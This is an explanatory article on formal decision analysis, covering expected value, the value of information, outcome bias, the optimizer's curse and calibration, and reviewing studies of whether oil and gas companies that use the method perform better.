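# The measured effectiveness of formal decision analysis in organizations

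## What decision analysis is and what it would mean for it to work

Decision analysis is a formal method for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. The analyst lists the options, assigns a probability and a value to each option's possible results, and compares the options by expected value, which is the average of the values of an option's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford turned older ideas about probability and choice into a working method in the 1960s. Oil companies, drug companies and government agencies have since used it on decisions worth millions or billions of dollars. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to determine whether organizations that use it choose better than they would have without it.

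### One well

Suppose a company holds the right to drill at a single site. The well would cost $10 million, and the company's geologists put the chance of oil at 25%. Before subtracting the cost of the well, a find would be worth $60 million and a dry hole nothing. If the company doesn't drill, it neither gains nor loses.

For an option with possible results v₁, v₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the formula is

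Expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Drilling yields either a profit of 50 or a loss of 10, so its expected value is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × (−10) = 5. Passing has an expected value of 0. A company that goes by expected value therefore drills, despite a 75% chance of losing 10. Over many wells like this one, it would earn an average of 5 per well. Drilling has the higher expected value as long as the chance of oil exceeds 10/60, or about 17%.

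Analysts often draw such a problem as a decision tree. The tree forks wherever the company makes a choice or chance determines an outcome, and every path ends in a payoff. The analyst works backwards from the payoffs, averaging at the chance forks and picking the best branch at the choice forks. The tree is hardly necessary for one well, but it becomes useful when one choice follows another.

The figure of 60 is uncertain because it depends on the size of the reservoir, the share of the oil that the company can recover and the price of oil. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this uncertainty by running the model thousands of times. On each run, a computer draws every input at random from a stated distribution and calculates the result. Together, the runs give a distribution of results instead of a single number. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, in a paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings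 on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), simulated auctions of oil leases because they could not solve the equations for realistic cases. In their simulation of a frontier as uncertain as Alaska's North Slope, with 12 serious bidders, the highest estimate of a tract's reserves was on average about four times the true amount.

Expected value also ignores how much a loss would hurt. As Oil & Gas Journal's *Software Uses Risk Attitude in Prospect Appraisal* points out, a firm that invests on expected value alone behaves as if it were indifferent to risk and had unlimited capital. Utility theory replaces each money result with a number that reflects what the result is worth to a particular decision maker. A common choice is u(w) = −e^(−w/R), where w is the money result and R, the risk tolerance, is larger for firms that can bear larger losses. For a company with an R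 of 500, the well is worth as much as a guaranteed 4.3, so the company should drill. For a company with an R of 50, the same well, with the same geology and probabilities, is worth slightly less than nothing (−0.4), so the company should pass.

### What information is worth

Before drilling, the company might try to learn more. Imagine a perfectly reliable test for oil. The company would drill in the 25% of cases where the test found oil, earn 50 each time, and walk away from the rest, for an expected value of 0.25 × 50 = 12.5. Without the test it had 5. The difference, 7.5, is the value of perfect information, and it equals the expected loss on dry holes that the company no longer drills. In general:

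Value of information = expected value of the best choice with the information − expected value of the best choice without it

No real test is perfect, so 7.5 is the most that any survey of this site could be worth. A seismic survey, which maps rock layers by the echoes of sound waves, might be right 80% of the time whether or not oil is present. Out of 100 sites like this one, 25 hold oil. The survey comes back positive at 20 of those and, wrongly, at 15 of the 75 dry sites. The chance of oil is therefore 20 in 35, or 57%, after a positive reading and 5 in 65, or 8%, after a negative one. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising probabilities in this way when new evidence arrives. If the company drills only after a positive reading, its expected value rises from 5 to 8.5, so the survey is worth 3.5.

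Suppose instead that the survey is right only 60% of the time. A negative reading then lowers the chance of oil from 25% to 18%. That is still above the break-even 17%, so the company drills whatever the reading and the survey is worth nothing. *The value of seismic information* (Pickering and Bickel, 2006) says that information must be relevant (able to change beliefs), material (able to change the decision) and economic (worth its cost). The 60% survey is relevant but not material. The 80% survey is both, but it is not economic if the contractor charges 4 for it.

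Their example has 12 identical drilling targets, each with a 75% chance of success. If the company can afford to drill all 12, a survey that is right 75% of the time has no value, because even a target with a bad reading is worth drilling. If the budget covers only six wells, the same survey is worth about $45 million, because it helps the company choose which targets to drill.

Bratvold, Bickel and Lohne (2009) conclude in *Value of Information in the Oil and Gas Industry* that reducing uncertainty or increasing confidence has value only through its effect on a particular decision. A bidding problem of Howard's, also in the 1984 collection, shows that the value of information can be far out of proportion to the amount of uncertainty. A company must bid for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. The range of possible rival bids is twice as wide as the range of possible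 costs, yet learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the cost. A company that knows the rival bid can bid just below it or stay out, while knowing its own cost helps it much less in deciding what to bid.

### Where the method came from

*Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) traces the foundations of decision analysis to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 proposed expected utility to explain why people buy insurance. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of maximizing expected utility from a few axioms about preferences between gambles. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the rule to situations where the probabilities aren't given, using a person's own degrees of belief instead. Businesses needed this extension because a firm launching a new product has no table of past frequencies to consult.

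At Harvard Business School, Raiffa joined Robert Schlaifer, a classicist by training who had taught himself statistics, and in 1961 they published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) recalls that they and their students collected probability judgments from engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford, and that he began drawing decision trees because many of his business students were bright but knew little mathematics. He also supervised C. Jackson Grayson's thesis on how independent oil operators decide where to drill, published as *Decisions under uncertainty* (1960). Grayson wrote that operators sometimes decided on the basis of "hunches, rumors, waves of optimism", as quoted in Novel Investor's reading notes, *Decisions Under Uncertainty by C. Jackson Grayson Jr*. Raiffa pushed him to go beyond describing these habits and to advise on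 the odds of finding oil and on sharing the risk with partners.

Howard coined the name "decision analysis" and used it in print in 1966. Raiffa arrived at the same name independently. *Engineering Good Decisions* (Matheson et al., 2026) reports that when someone at a General Electric seminar asked Howard whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste, he answered "Of course" and spent the night wondering how.

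### The effect of an analysis

The company in the example has now paid for a study. The study is correct, the recommendation is to drill, and the company drills. What did the study achieve? That depends on what the company would have done otherwise, its counterfactual choice:

Effect of the analysis = value of the choice made with the analysis − value of the counterfactual choice − cost of the analysis

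If the managers were going to drill anyway, a flawless study added nothing to this decision, and the company lost the fee it paid for the study. The table assumes that the 25% chance of oil is correct, that the study costs 0.2 and that the 80% survey costs 2.

| Choice without the study | Choice with the study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | Drill | −0.2 |
| Pass | Drill | +4.8 |
| Drill | Buy the survey, drill only if it is positive | +1.3 |
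| Drill | Pass, because of a mistake in the study | −5.2 |

Only the choice made with the study ever happens. The choice that would have been made without it has to be reconstructed, and people who commissioned or sold the study have reasons to reconstruct it in the study's favor. Pickering, who worked for the seismic contractor WesternGeco, and Bickel describe a real well whose planned path the operator raised after a survey showed that water had moved up through the reservoir. The well then produced 30,000 barrels of oil a day with no water. The survey plainly changed the choice, but how much it was worth depends on what the original path would have produced, which is unknown because that path was never drilled.

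A study that confirms a plan can still be worth commissioning. In a 1968 paper in the same collection, James Matheson values an analysis in advance, by how much its possible findings would improve the decision. Suppose the company commissions 20 studies at 0.2 each. Eighteen confirm what the managers would have done, and two lead them to drill wells they would have passed up, each with an expected value of 5. The studies cost 4 in total and add 10 in expected value. Anyone who looked only at the two studies that changed a decision would overrate the method, and anyone who sampled only the other 18 would think it useless.

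### Four links

A decision analysis can fail to help a company at any of four steps. Someone has to do the analysis well, the analysis has to change what the decision makers believe, the new beliefs have to change their choice, and the new choice has to have better results than the one they would have made otherwise.

The analysis may be bad. If the true chance of oil is 10%, the expected value of drilling is −4, and a company that relies on an estimate of 25% will drill at an expected loss, with added confidence. Experts do make such errors. When Raiffa and Schlaifer asked specialists for ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time, the ranges contained it only about a third of the time. But an estimate of 25% still leads to the right choice if the true chance is 20%, because both are above the break-even point. Leaving out an option can do more damage than a wrong number.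 McNamee and Celona (2008) say in *Decision Analysis for the Professional* that the method's real contribution is in defining the problem and identifying the alternatives. If a company compares only "drill" and "pass", it never evaluates the survey.

A sound analysis may not change anyone's beliefs. The managers may already have thought the chance was about 25%, or the exploration chief may be sure that the site is dry and remain sure after reading the 25% estimate in the report.

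An analysis can also change a manager's beliefs without changing what he does. A manager who lowers his estimate of the chance of oil from 50% to 25% still drills. Another accepts that drilling is worth 5 but has already spent the year's budget, so he doesn't drill. Matheson and colleagues describe how practitioners came to distinguish clarity about the best action from commitment to it, because in large organizations commitment requires people to participate and settle conflicts. A study can therefore be valuable even if it changes nobody's opinion of the geology. If the managers had always meant to drill but would have argued until the lease ran out, there would have been no well without the study, so ending the argument was worth 5 minus the study's fee.

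Finally, the changed choice may be no better than the old one. Suppose the company drills because of the study, but the crew runs so far over budget that the well costs 20, which makes the expected value −5. Or suppose the company takes the 10 from another project that would have earned 8. A dry hole alone doesn't prove that the new choice was no better, since a good decision can have a bad outcome and this well comes up dry three times in four.

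An analysis improves results only if all four links hold. If each held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, about one analysis in four would improve results (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The 0.7 is only an illustration, but a sound method that is competently practiced most of the time could, in this way, still have only a small effect on an organization's results.

### Adoption, accuracy, influence and improvement

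The claim that decision analysis "works" can mean different things. One is that organizations use it, which surveys of companies can measure. Use is often lower than advocates would like. But use is weak evidence of benefit, since a company may do the analysis because its board or bank expects it.

Accuracy is how closely estimates match what happens. If geologists accurately estimate a 25% chance of oil at each of 200 sites, about 50 of the sites should hold oil. An organization can have accurate estimates and still not use them, because it makes every decision before they arrive.

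To establish that an analysis influenced a decision, an investigator has to find out whether the choice would have been different without it. Influence can be harmful as well as beneficial, as the last row of the table shows.

Improvement is the effect defined above, and the other three can all be present without it. Smith and von Winterfeldt distinguish whether decision makers find a model helpful from whether it helps them make better decisions, which they call "more difficult to ascertain". Most published cases address the first question. *Decision Analysis and Its Application in the Choice Between Two Wildcat Oil Ventures*, for instance, describes how an independent producer used a decision tree that took account of his attitude to risk to choose between two drilling sites, and calls the model useful. Judging whether the tree improved his choice would require knowing which site he would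 have picked without it and what each site was worth.

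## Why outcomes alone rarely show whether a decision was good

Whether a well finds oil is a poor test of a single drilling decision, because a sound choice can still end in a dry hole. Decision analysts therefore distinguish the outcome of a decision from decision quality, which is how well the choice follows from the options, information and values that the decision maker had at the time.

Definitions of a good decision vary in strictness. *What's a Good Decision?* (Walls, 2016) requires only that the choice be logically consistent with the decision maker's alternatives, information and values. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (2024), by the consultants Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, also requires a properly framed problem, creative alternatives, reliable information and a commitment to act. Suppose a company drills because its geologists put the chance of oil at 25%, when a competent review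 of their data would have put it at 10%. The choice meets Walls's definition because it follows from the company's information, but it fails the consultants' definition because that information was unreliable. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) adds practicality, since a choice that fits the facts and the organization's values can still be a disaster if it comes at the wrong time or if employees or politicians reject it.

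Under all of these definitions, a lucky outcome does not make a decision good. Spetzler and colleagues give the example of someone who makes the bad decision to drive home after too many drinks but arrives without an accident.

### Outcome bias

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes five experiments in which participants knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known, and only the result varied.

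In one experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven pairs of matching cases, the average gap was 0.70.

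The students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the description revealed, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result of the rejected option also affected the ratings. They rated taking the sure $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

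In another experiment, students read about a fellow student who drew a card from each of two decks. A red card won $20 for both the reader and the fellow student. Half the cards in one deck were red, but nobody knew the proportion in the other. In one version, the fellow student tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck holds few red cards. The losers had therefore decided better than the winners. Yet of the 29 students who read about a winner, 13 became more willing to let that person choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about a loser, three became more willing and 12 less.

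*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a larger gap than in the original. It is less clear that people who judge this way violate their own standards. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked said outcomes should not count, but most people in the replication thought they should. The 44 who disagreed still gave higher ratings after a success. All these participants judged strangers in short written cases, but Aiyer and colleagues also cite research on basketball coaches, who are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when it was narrow and uninformative.

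Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of whether a decision was good. Baron and Hershey accept them as evidence when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to misreport it. The outcomes of a series of similar decisions also help show whether the estimated odds were right. If an exploration chief gives five wells an 80% chance of success each and all five are dry, the board should doubt the chief's figures, because five independent wells with those odds would all fail only about once in 3,000 times.

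### How many wells it would take

Most real differences are much smaller than that. Suppose that 30% of wells strike oil when companies choose sites without decision analysis, and that analysis raises the rate to 35%. If a find is worth $60 million, as in the earlier example, the extra five points add $3 million per well on average. But the result of a single well shows almost nothing about this benefit. An observer who starts out 50% sure that a company uses analysis should be 54% sure after a find and 48% sure after a dry hole.

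To detect the benefit, a researcher would have to compare many wells of each kind. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and count a difference as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With n wells in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

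√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / n] = √(0.4375 / n)

The 5% rule requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To reach that level 80% of the time, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, which makes 2.80 in all. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 0.4375 × (2.80 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,370

The researcher needs about 1,370 wells in each group. A company that drills 20 wells a year would take almost 70 years to fill one group. With 50 wells in each group, the chance of detecting the difference is about 8%. In roughly a quarter of comparisons that size, the wells chosen without analysis would strike oil more often.

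Even 1,370 wells per group is optimistic. If analysis changes only one choice in ten, and raises the success rate by five percentage points for those choices alone, the average gain falls to half a point and each group needs more than 130,000 wells. The formula also applies only if wells succeed or fail independently, but wells in the same basin tend to succeed or fail together. If the wells come in clusters of 20, with a correlation of just 0.05 within each cluster, the required number nearly doubles. The success rate is also a crude measure, because a company can raise it by drilling only small, safe prospects and earn less as a result. Profit is a better measure, but it varies far more from well to well because one giant field can outweigh dozens of modest finds.

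Organizations make many important decisions only rarely. A company may build a refinery or buy a competitor once in a decade. By the time the results are known, the managers who made the choice may have left, and prices and technology may have changed so much that the results are a poor guide to the next decision.

Walls points out that companies also rarely learn what a rejected option would have produced. A company that passes up a drilling site learns what was there only if someone else drills it. Baron and Hershey suggest reanalyzing a failed decision from the position of the person who made it. This works best if someone wrote down the options and probabilities beforehand, because people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

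### The optimizer's curse

Even if a company keeps good records and they show that its projects earned less on average than its analysts predicted, the analysts were not necessarily too optimistic. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The optimizer's curse*.

"The Optimizer's Curse" (Smith and Winkler, 2006) defines an option's true value as the expected value that an analyst would calculate with unlimited time and money. A real study produces an estimate with some error. Even if the errors average zero for every option, the highest estimate tends to be too high, because an option can rank first either because it is good or because its error happened to be high. A company that picks the option with the highest estimate will therefore be disappointed on average.

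If ten projects are each worth exactly $100 million, and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $20 million, the highest estimate will be about 1.54 standard deviations too high on average. The project that looks best will therefore seem to be worth about $131 million but will turn out to be worth $100 million. The excess is smaller with fewer options, averaging 0.85 standard deviations with three and 0.56 with two.

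Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment can never be negative. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, and let c be the chosen option and b the one that is truly best. Then

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

because the chosen option has the highest estimate and the best option has the highest true value. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side must average zero or more.

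Ten identical projects are the worst case. When options differ in true value, the company is more likely to pick the best one. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the company picks the best of them 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54s. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changed this last figure from the original paper's 0.22 after a reader noticed an error in the simulation. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same estimate of the oil in place, a mistake in that estimate raises or lowers the estimated value of all the plans together, without making any one look better than the others.

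The size of the shortfall can therefore help a reviewer judge whether selection alone explains it. In the example, selection can explain an average shortfall of at most $31 million. If the company's projects fall short by $60 million on average, something else contributed, perhaps optimism among the people who proposed them. An average shortfall of $20 million is consistent with unbiased estimates but doesn't prove that they were unbiased.

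A similar effect, the winner's curse, occurs in auctions, because the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

### Correcting the estimates

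Smith and Winkler propose to treat each estimate as evidence and to combine it, by Bayes' rule, with a prior, meaning a view of what such projects are usually worth. If the true values of comparable projects are normally distributed around a mean of m with a standard deviation of t, and the estimates err with a standard deviation of s, then

Corrected estimate = m + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (estimate − m)

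With m at 100 and both t and s at 20, the fraction is one half, so an estimate of 140 shrinks to 120. If the projects are all identical, t is zero and every estimate shrinks to 100, which removes the entire $31 million excess. The correction is needed because a company choosing among projects needs to know the average true value of those estimated at 140, and unbiasedness means only that estimates for projects truly worth 100 average 100.

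When all the estimates are equally precise, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged, so the company picks the same project but budgets for less. When precision differs, shrinking can change which project the company picks. Suppose project A has an estimate of 130 with a typical error of 10, and project B has an estimate of 140 with a typical error of 40. With the same prior, A shrinks to 124 and B to 108, so the company should choose A.

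A company may need one method for choosing and another for forecasting. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated experiments that compare versions of a product or policy. Picking the version with the highest raw average worked best for avoiding a poor choice. The best way to predict the winner's performance depended on how much the versions differed. It helped to pick the winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with another when the versions were nearly alike, but the raw average did best when they differed greatly.

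The weak point of the correction is the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions should come from, and a commenter on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raises the same doubt. A company with a long record can estimate the prior from its own past. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this with online experiments at Meta and reports less bias and more reliable ranges than existing methods. A company considering its second merger has no such record. If its managers choose the prior by judgment, they can bring back the optimism that the correction should remove.

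### Could any result count against the method?

If a dry hole doesn't show that a decision was bad, and disappointing profits don't show that the estimates were biased, a skeptic may wonder what would ever count against decision analysis. The objection has four steps:

1. Advocates judge a decision by the reasoning behind it, whatever its result.
2. When a well-analyzed decision turns out badly, they can blame luck, and when it turns out well, they can credit the method.
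3. So no result could count against the method.
4. A claim that no result could count against carries no information about the world.

Spetzler and colleagues hold that people who follow their process can know a decision is good when they make it. They consider the work complete when the decision makers are satisfied that more effort would not be worthwhile. Glöckner and Betsch (2011) quote Karl Popper in *The empirical content of theories in judgment and decision making*: "the more a statement forbids, the more it says about the world".

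The argument's third step does not follow from its second. Bad luck can explain one dry hole, but not thousands. If analysis raises the success rate from 30% to 35%, then 5,000 wells chosen with analysis will almost certainly do better than 5,000 comparable wells chosen without it, so finding no improvement would be strong evidence against that claim. No result can refute the statement that a choice consistent with the available information is a good decision, because that statement is a definition.

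The objection is valid when advocates offer the definition, or the method's own figures, as evidence of better results. Spetzler and colleagues describe a team whose boldest strategy had, according to the team's analysis, four times the potential value of any other option. That figure was an estimate, and the highest of several, so the optimizer's curse applies to it. Checking whether the gain was real would require comparing what the strategy earned with what the company would have earned otherwise.

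According to an article published by INFORMS (2009), a professional society for operations research, a proper test of decision analysis would involve tracking a significant number of decisions over a long period and comparing them with decisions by people who used other methods, much as in a drug trial. The article quotes the decision analyst Robert Clemen, who found that "virtually no research" had compared decision analysis with the alternatives.

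### What calibration can and cannot show

The analysis of one large project may contain dozens of probabilities about costs, dates and volumes. These can be tested sooner than the decision itself, because many of the actual costs, dates and volumes are known long before the project's final profit. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

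A test of calibration also needs less data, because it compares outcomes with the stated probability instead of with a second group. If analysts say 30% and the true rate is 35%, about 675 independent forecasts give an 80% chance of detecting the error, compared with 2,740 wells in the two-group comparison. Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If an expert's ranges should contain the true figure half the time but do so only a third of the time, about 70 ranges would be enough. Errors in forecasts of rare events are harder to detect. An analyst who puts a 2% risk at 1% would have to make almost 1,000 such forecasts before the error was likely to show.

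Two perfectly calibrated forecasts can differ in how useful they are. Suppose that 30 of 100 sites hold oil. One geologist gives every site a 30% chance. Another gives 50 sites a 50% chance and the rest a 10% chance, and oil is found at 25 of the first group and five of the second. Both geologists are perfectly calibrated. At the earlier payoffs, a profit of $50 million or a loss of $10 million per site, the company would use the first geologist's forecasts to drill all 100 sites and earn $800 million. With the second geologist's forecasts, it would drill only the 50 likelier sites and earn $1 billion.

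Accurate probabilities may also not change any decision, for example when a corrected estimate is still above the break-even point. A calibration record wouldn't show whether the analysts had overlooked a better option or misunderstood what the company wanted. The company also can't check the probabilities estimated for sites it never drilled.

Calibration is thus evidence mainly about whether the analysis was sound, the first of the four links between an analysis and a better result. To find out whether choices improved, researchers need a comparison group of similar decisions made without the method. Companies that use decision analysis may be larger, richer or better managed than companies that don't, and any of these differences could raise profits by itself, a problem called confounding. A randomized trial avoids confounding by assigning the analysis at random. Without random assignment,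 researchers can adjust only for the differences between companies that they thought to measure.

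## Oil and gas companies: does more decision analysis go with better results?

Oil companies were among the first to use decision analysis, and they make many similar bets under great uncertainty. If the method improves company results, the improvement should be easier to find in oil than in most industries. Robert Clemen, the decision analyst who had found almost no research comparing the method with its alternatives, called for such studies in an unpublished 1999 paper. He believed that many organizations ignored decision analysis because nobody had shown that its users did better. He wrote that "asking whether decision analysis works is risky" because consultants and academics could lose clients or jobs if the answer was no, and he thought this was why nobody had looked.

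In a later chapter in Kugler, Smith and colleagues' *Decision Modeling and Behavior in Complex and Uncertain Environments* (2008), Clemen called a method weakly effective if it leads to choices that people can be shown to prefer before they learn the results. He called it strongly effective if it helps them get more of what they want in the long run.

Fiona Macmillan, a doctoral student at the University of Aberdeen, tried to test the stronger standard on whole companies. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Investment Decision-Making in the Upstream Oil and Gas Industry* (2000), she considered an experiment that would assign decision analysis to some companies at random, but rejected it because no company would let its rivals have a possible advantage for years. Instead, she asked whether companies that used more decision analysis were also more successful.

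### Scoring the companies

Macmillan interviewed staff at 27 of the 31 companies operating in the UK's oil and gas industry in March 1998. She then gave 20 companies a sophistication score, based on how many formal techniques each company used and how fully it used them. The score had 14 criteria, and a company generally earned two points for using a technique routinely, one for using it partially and none for not using it.

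The criteria ranged from simple calculations, such as the payback period and discounted cash flow (which gives less weight to money that arrives later), to Monte Carlo simulation, decision trees and utility theory. A few concerned habits, such as using one agreed definition of "risk" across the company. The maximum was 28 points, but the totals ran only from 3 to 17. The number of companies at each level for some of the techniques shows why.

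| Technique | Routine use | Partial use | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted cash flow | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo simulation of a prospect's reserves | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Expected value from a decision tree | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Low, middle and high reserves in the economic model | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Monte Carlo simulation of a prospect's economics | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Utility theory | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Most companies simulated how much oil a prospect might hold, but almost none did the same for the money it might make. They usually ran the economic model on a single figure for reserves, so the calculation of value left out the rest of the distribution. One of Macmillan's interviewees, quoted in PDM's *Decision Making in upstream*, complained that "people still want one figure" after all the simulation.

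The seven more advanced criteria accounted for only about an eighth of the points the companies earned, so the score mostly measures how fully a company used basic tools. It can't show what a complete decision analysis is worth to an oil company, because hardly any of these companies did one.

### The correlations

Macmillan ranked the companies by score and compared this order with their order on seven measures of performance. Fourteen of the 20 shared a total with at least one other company, and she broke the ties with other material from the interviews. For n companies, the rank correlation is

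ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. One measure was a ranking of oil companies by the investment firm Prudential Securities, which included nine of Macmillan's companies. Their squared differences add up to 48, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 48)/(9 × 80) = 0.60.

The last column of the table gives the smallest correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test for a positive relationship.

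| Measure of performance | Companies | Correlation with score | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved reserves | 14 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Value of UK assets | 16 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Prudential ranking | 9 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Market capitalization | 13 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Number of employees | 17 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Price-earnings ratio | 13 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Return on equity | 17 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Proved reserves are the oil and gas that a company can be reasonably certain of recovering under current prices and costs. The value of UK assets is the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimate of what a company's UK reserves and exploration prospects are worth.

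Macmillan also divided the companies with data on reserves into three groups by score. The top five had significantly larger reserves than the bottom four, but the middle five did not differ clearly from either. Much of the relationship depends on the nine companies at the two ends.

### From correlation to cause

Several other explanations must be ruled out before these correlations support the claim that decision analysis improves results. The easiest to check is chance. Seven independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time. The correlations with proved reserves and UK asset value remain significant even at the 0.5% level, which is strict enough to allow for seven tests, but those with the Prudential ranking and market capitalization do not. The four results that are significant at the 5% level are also not independent, because a company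 with large reserves will usually have a high market value as well.

Company size is a more serious problem. Macmillan uses market capitalization as a measure of size, and proved reserves partly as a proxy for it. UK asset value is also a total, so it will tend to be higher for a company with more fields, however well the company chose them. Larger companies also have more reason to use formal analysis. As Macmillan observes, they have to rank many opportunities against one another, and power is spread among people who may not fully trust each other.

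Size could therefore raise both the score and the reserves. If size correlated at 0.75 with the score and 0.95 with reserves, the score and reserves would correlate at about 0.71 (0.75 × 0.95) even if analysis had no effect. Return on equity and the price-earnings ratio, which don't automatically rise with size, have the two weakest correlations in the table. These weak correlations don't rule out a benefit, because a study of 17 companies would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about half the time.

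The number of employees, an obvious measure of size, has a correlation of only 0.38 with the score, which is some evidence against this explanation. But many oil companies also employ people in refining and sales, so total staff is a rough measure of the size of their exploration and production business.

To address the effect of company size, Macmillan uses the Prudential ranking, which combines nine variables, including the cost of finding oil and the returns on producing it. She argues that it allows a fair comparison of small and large companies. It is the best evidence in the thesis for a benefit that size doesn't explain. Among the eight companies with both a Prudential rank and a figure for proved reserves, adjusting for reserves lowers the correlation between score and Prudential rank only from 0.71 to 0.64.

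But eight companies are too few to rule out chance. With all nine, the correlation of 0.60 just passes a one-tailed test but falls short of the 0.70 required by a two-tailed test, which also allows for a negative relationship. The ranking also includes only one of the eight lowest-scoring companies, so it mostly compares moderate users of the method with somewhat heavier users.

Success may also have led to the analysis, since a company with a run of good discoveries can afford software, specialists and courses. This is more likely to matter because a company earned full marks for decision trees, discounted cash flow and several other techniques only if it also trained its staff in them. Good management could also explain both the use of decision analysis and the discoveries.

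Decisions also take years to affect a company's results. In the North Sea, about seven years passed on average between the first spending on exploration and the commitment to develop a field, and another three or four before production began. Macmillan argues that this delay explains the weak result for return on equity, since the 1998 figures reflect decisions that companies made before most of them routinely used decision analysis.

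But the delay affects proved reserves too. A company can count oil as proved only if it has the facilities to bring the oil to market or can reasonably expect to build them, so many of these reserves must also have come from old decisions. The delay also doesn't explain the weak result for the price-earnings ratio very well, since share prices depend on what investors expect a company to earn.

Macmillan accepts that her study cannot show that decision analysis alone improves performance, or whether companies adopted it before or after they succeeded. She nevertheless concludes that the approach "contributes positively to organisational performance". The correlations cannot establish this, because they would be expected both if the method worked and if large, successful companies simply used more of it.

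### A survey of American companies

A larger survey found a much weaker relationship. Razak (2001), in *Assessment of Potential Oil and Gas Exploration Investments*, surveyed 864 American petroleum companies and received 221 completed questionnaires. Most came from small firms, with about 70% of the companies spending $10 million a year or less on exploration and other capital projects. Senior managers rated how much they used various methods and how strongly they agreed that their company's returns, revenues, profits, costs and reserves had improved over the past three years.

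Razak grouped the answers into broad factors and looked for those that best predicted the ratings of performance. Two remained in the final equation:

Performance = −0.02 + 0.22 × strategic factors + 0.17 × financial methods

Strategic factors and financial methods together explained about 10% of the differences in performance. The strategic factors included fit with the company's existing operations and attention to oil prices. The financial methods included net present value, which is the value today of a project's future cash flows, and sensitivity analysis, which shows how a result changes when an input does. A separate factor called "analytical methods" did not make it into the equation.

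The survey provides little evidence about decision analysis in particular, because few companies used decision theory or simulation. The positive result for financial methods is also open to doubt. The same manager rated both the methods and the performance, so an optimistic manager, or one proud of the company, could have given high marks to both. The equation doesn't adjust for company size either.

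### Were the forecasts calibrated?

A company's results depend on much more than any one analysis, but the forecasts that go into an analysis can be checked directly. When a company commits to developing a Norwegian oil field, it gives the government mean, low and high forecasts of each year's production. Production should have a 10% chance of falling below the low forecast, called P10, and a 90% chance of falling below the high forecast, called P90. If the forecasts are calibrated, production should fall between the two for about 80% of fields.

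Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues obtained these confidential forecasts for fields approved between 1995 and 2017 for their paper *Production Forecasting* (2020). They compared 32 of the forecasts with what the fields produced in their first four years. They counted from the year production actually began, so that late starts would not affect the comparison.

| Actual production | Calibrated forecasts | Norwegian fields |
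|---|---|---|
| Below P10 | 10% | 59% |
| Between P10 and P90 | 80% | 31% |
| Above P90 | 10% | 10% |

Production was below the mean forecast at 84% of the fields, and at roughly 30% it was less than half that forecast. Bad luck can't plausibly explain this, because with calibrated forecasts about three of the 32 fields should have fallen below P10, but 19 did.

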